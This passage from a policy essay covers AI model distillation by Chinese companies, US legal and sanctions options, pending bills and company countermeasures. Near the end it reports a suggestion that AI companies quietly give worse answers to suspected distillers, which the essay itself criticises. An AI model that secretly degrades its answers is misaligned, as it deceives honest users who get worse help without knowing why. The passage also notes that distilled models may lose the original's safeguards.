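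Distillation may also leave a company that uses it permanently behind. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and make developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. An American company that sells access to its models can still lose money to a rival that is a few months behind but charges much less.

The security risk depends on who uses the copied abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers had trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Sokhansanj wants a federal testing centre to measure whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities and whether free models already provide them. Such a study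 would cost little compared with a new sanctions programme.

### What the government can do

Federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over distillation. The most promising defendants would be resellers who run fake accounts from the United States or from a country that extradites. The engineers who ordered the data are mostly in China.

Sanctions can reach the Chinese companies themselves. But the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires theft of trade secrets, so the government could use it against distillation only by adopting the doubtful theory that distillation is such a theft. Sokhansanj warns that this definition could spread to private lawsuits. The Entity List doesn't require trade secret theft, because officials need only find a threat to American security or foreign policy. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou,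 2026), they had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, and it has kept releasing competitive models.

Congress is considering a bill aimed directly at distillation, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would have the government assess foreign campaigns against American models. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would also create a public list of offenders and make them eligible for the Entity List and for asset freezes. The bill treats legitimate distillation separately. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. It had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still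 urging Congress to pass it. The bill would add less than its title suggests, since the Commerce Department can already put companies on the Entity List.

A second, more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack, and that definition might be more valuable than the guidance itself.

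The executive branch has so far relied mainly on warnings, diplomacy and the White House's April promise to work with the companies. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule could slow distillers, who need chips to train on the answers they collect, but it also applies to companies that don't distil.

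The companies can do a lot without new laws. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The September advisory suggests that companies could also quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This is more troubling, because an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing why.

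Better detection is more attractive, especially if the companies share what they find, because a reseller that OpenAI bans can switch to Anthropic the next day. But rivals may hesitate to exchange information about customers for fear of breaking competition law, so Sokhansanj proposes official guidance on what they may share. Prosecutors could also use the shared records to pursue resellers for fraud, without having to persuade a court that a model's answers are secret.
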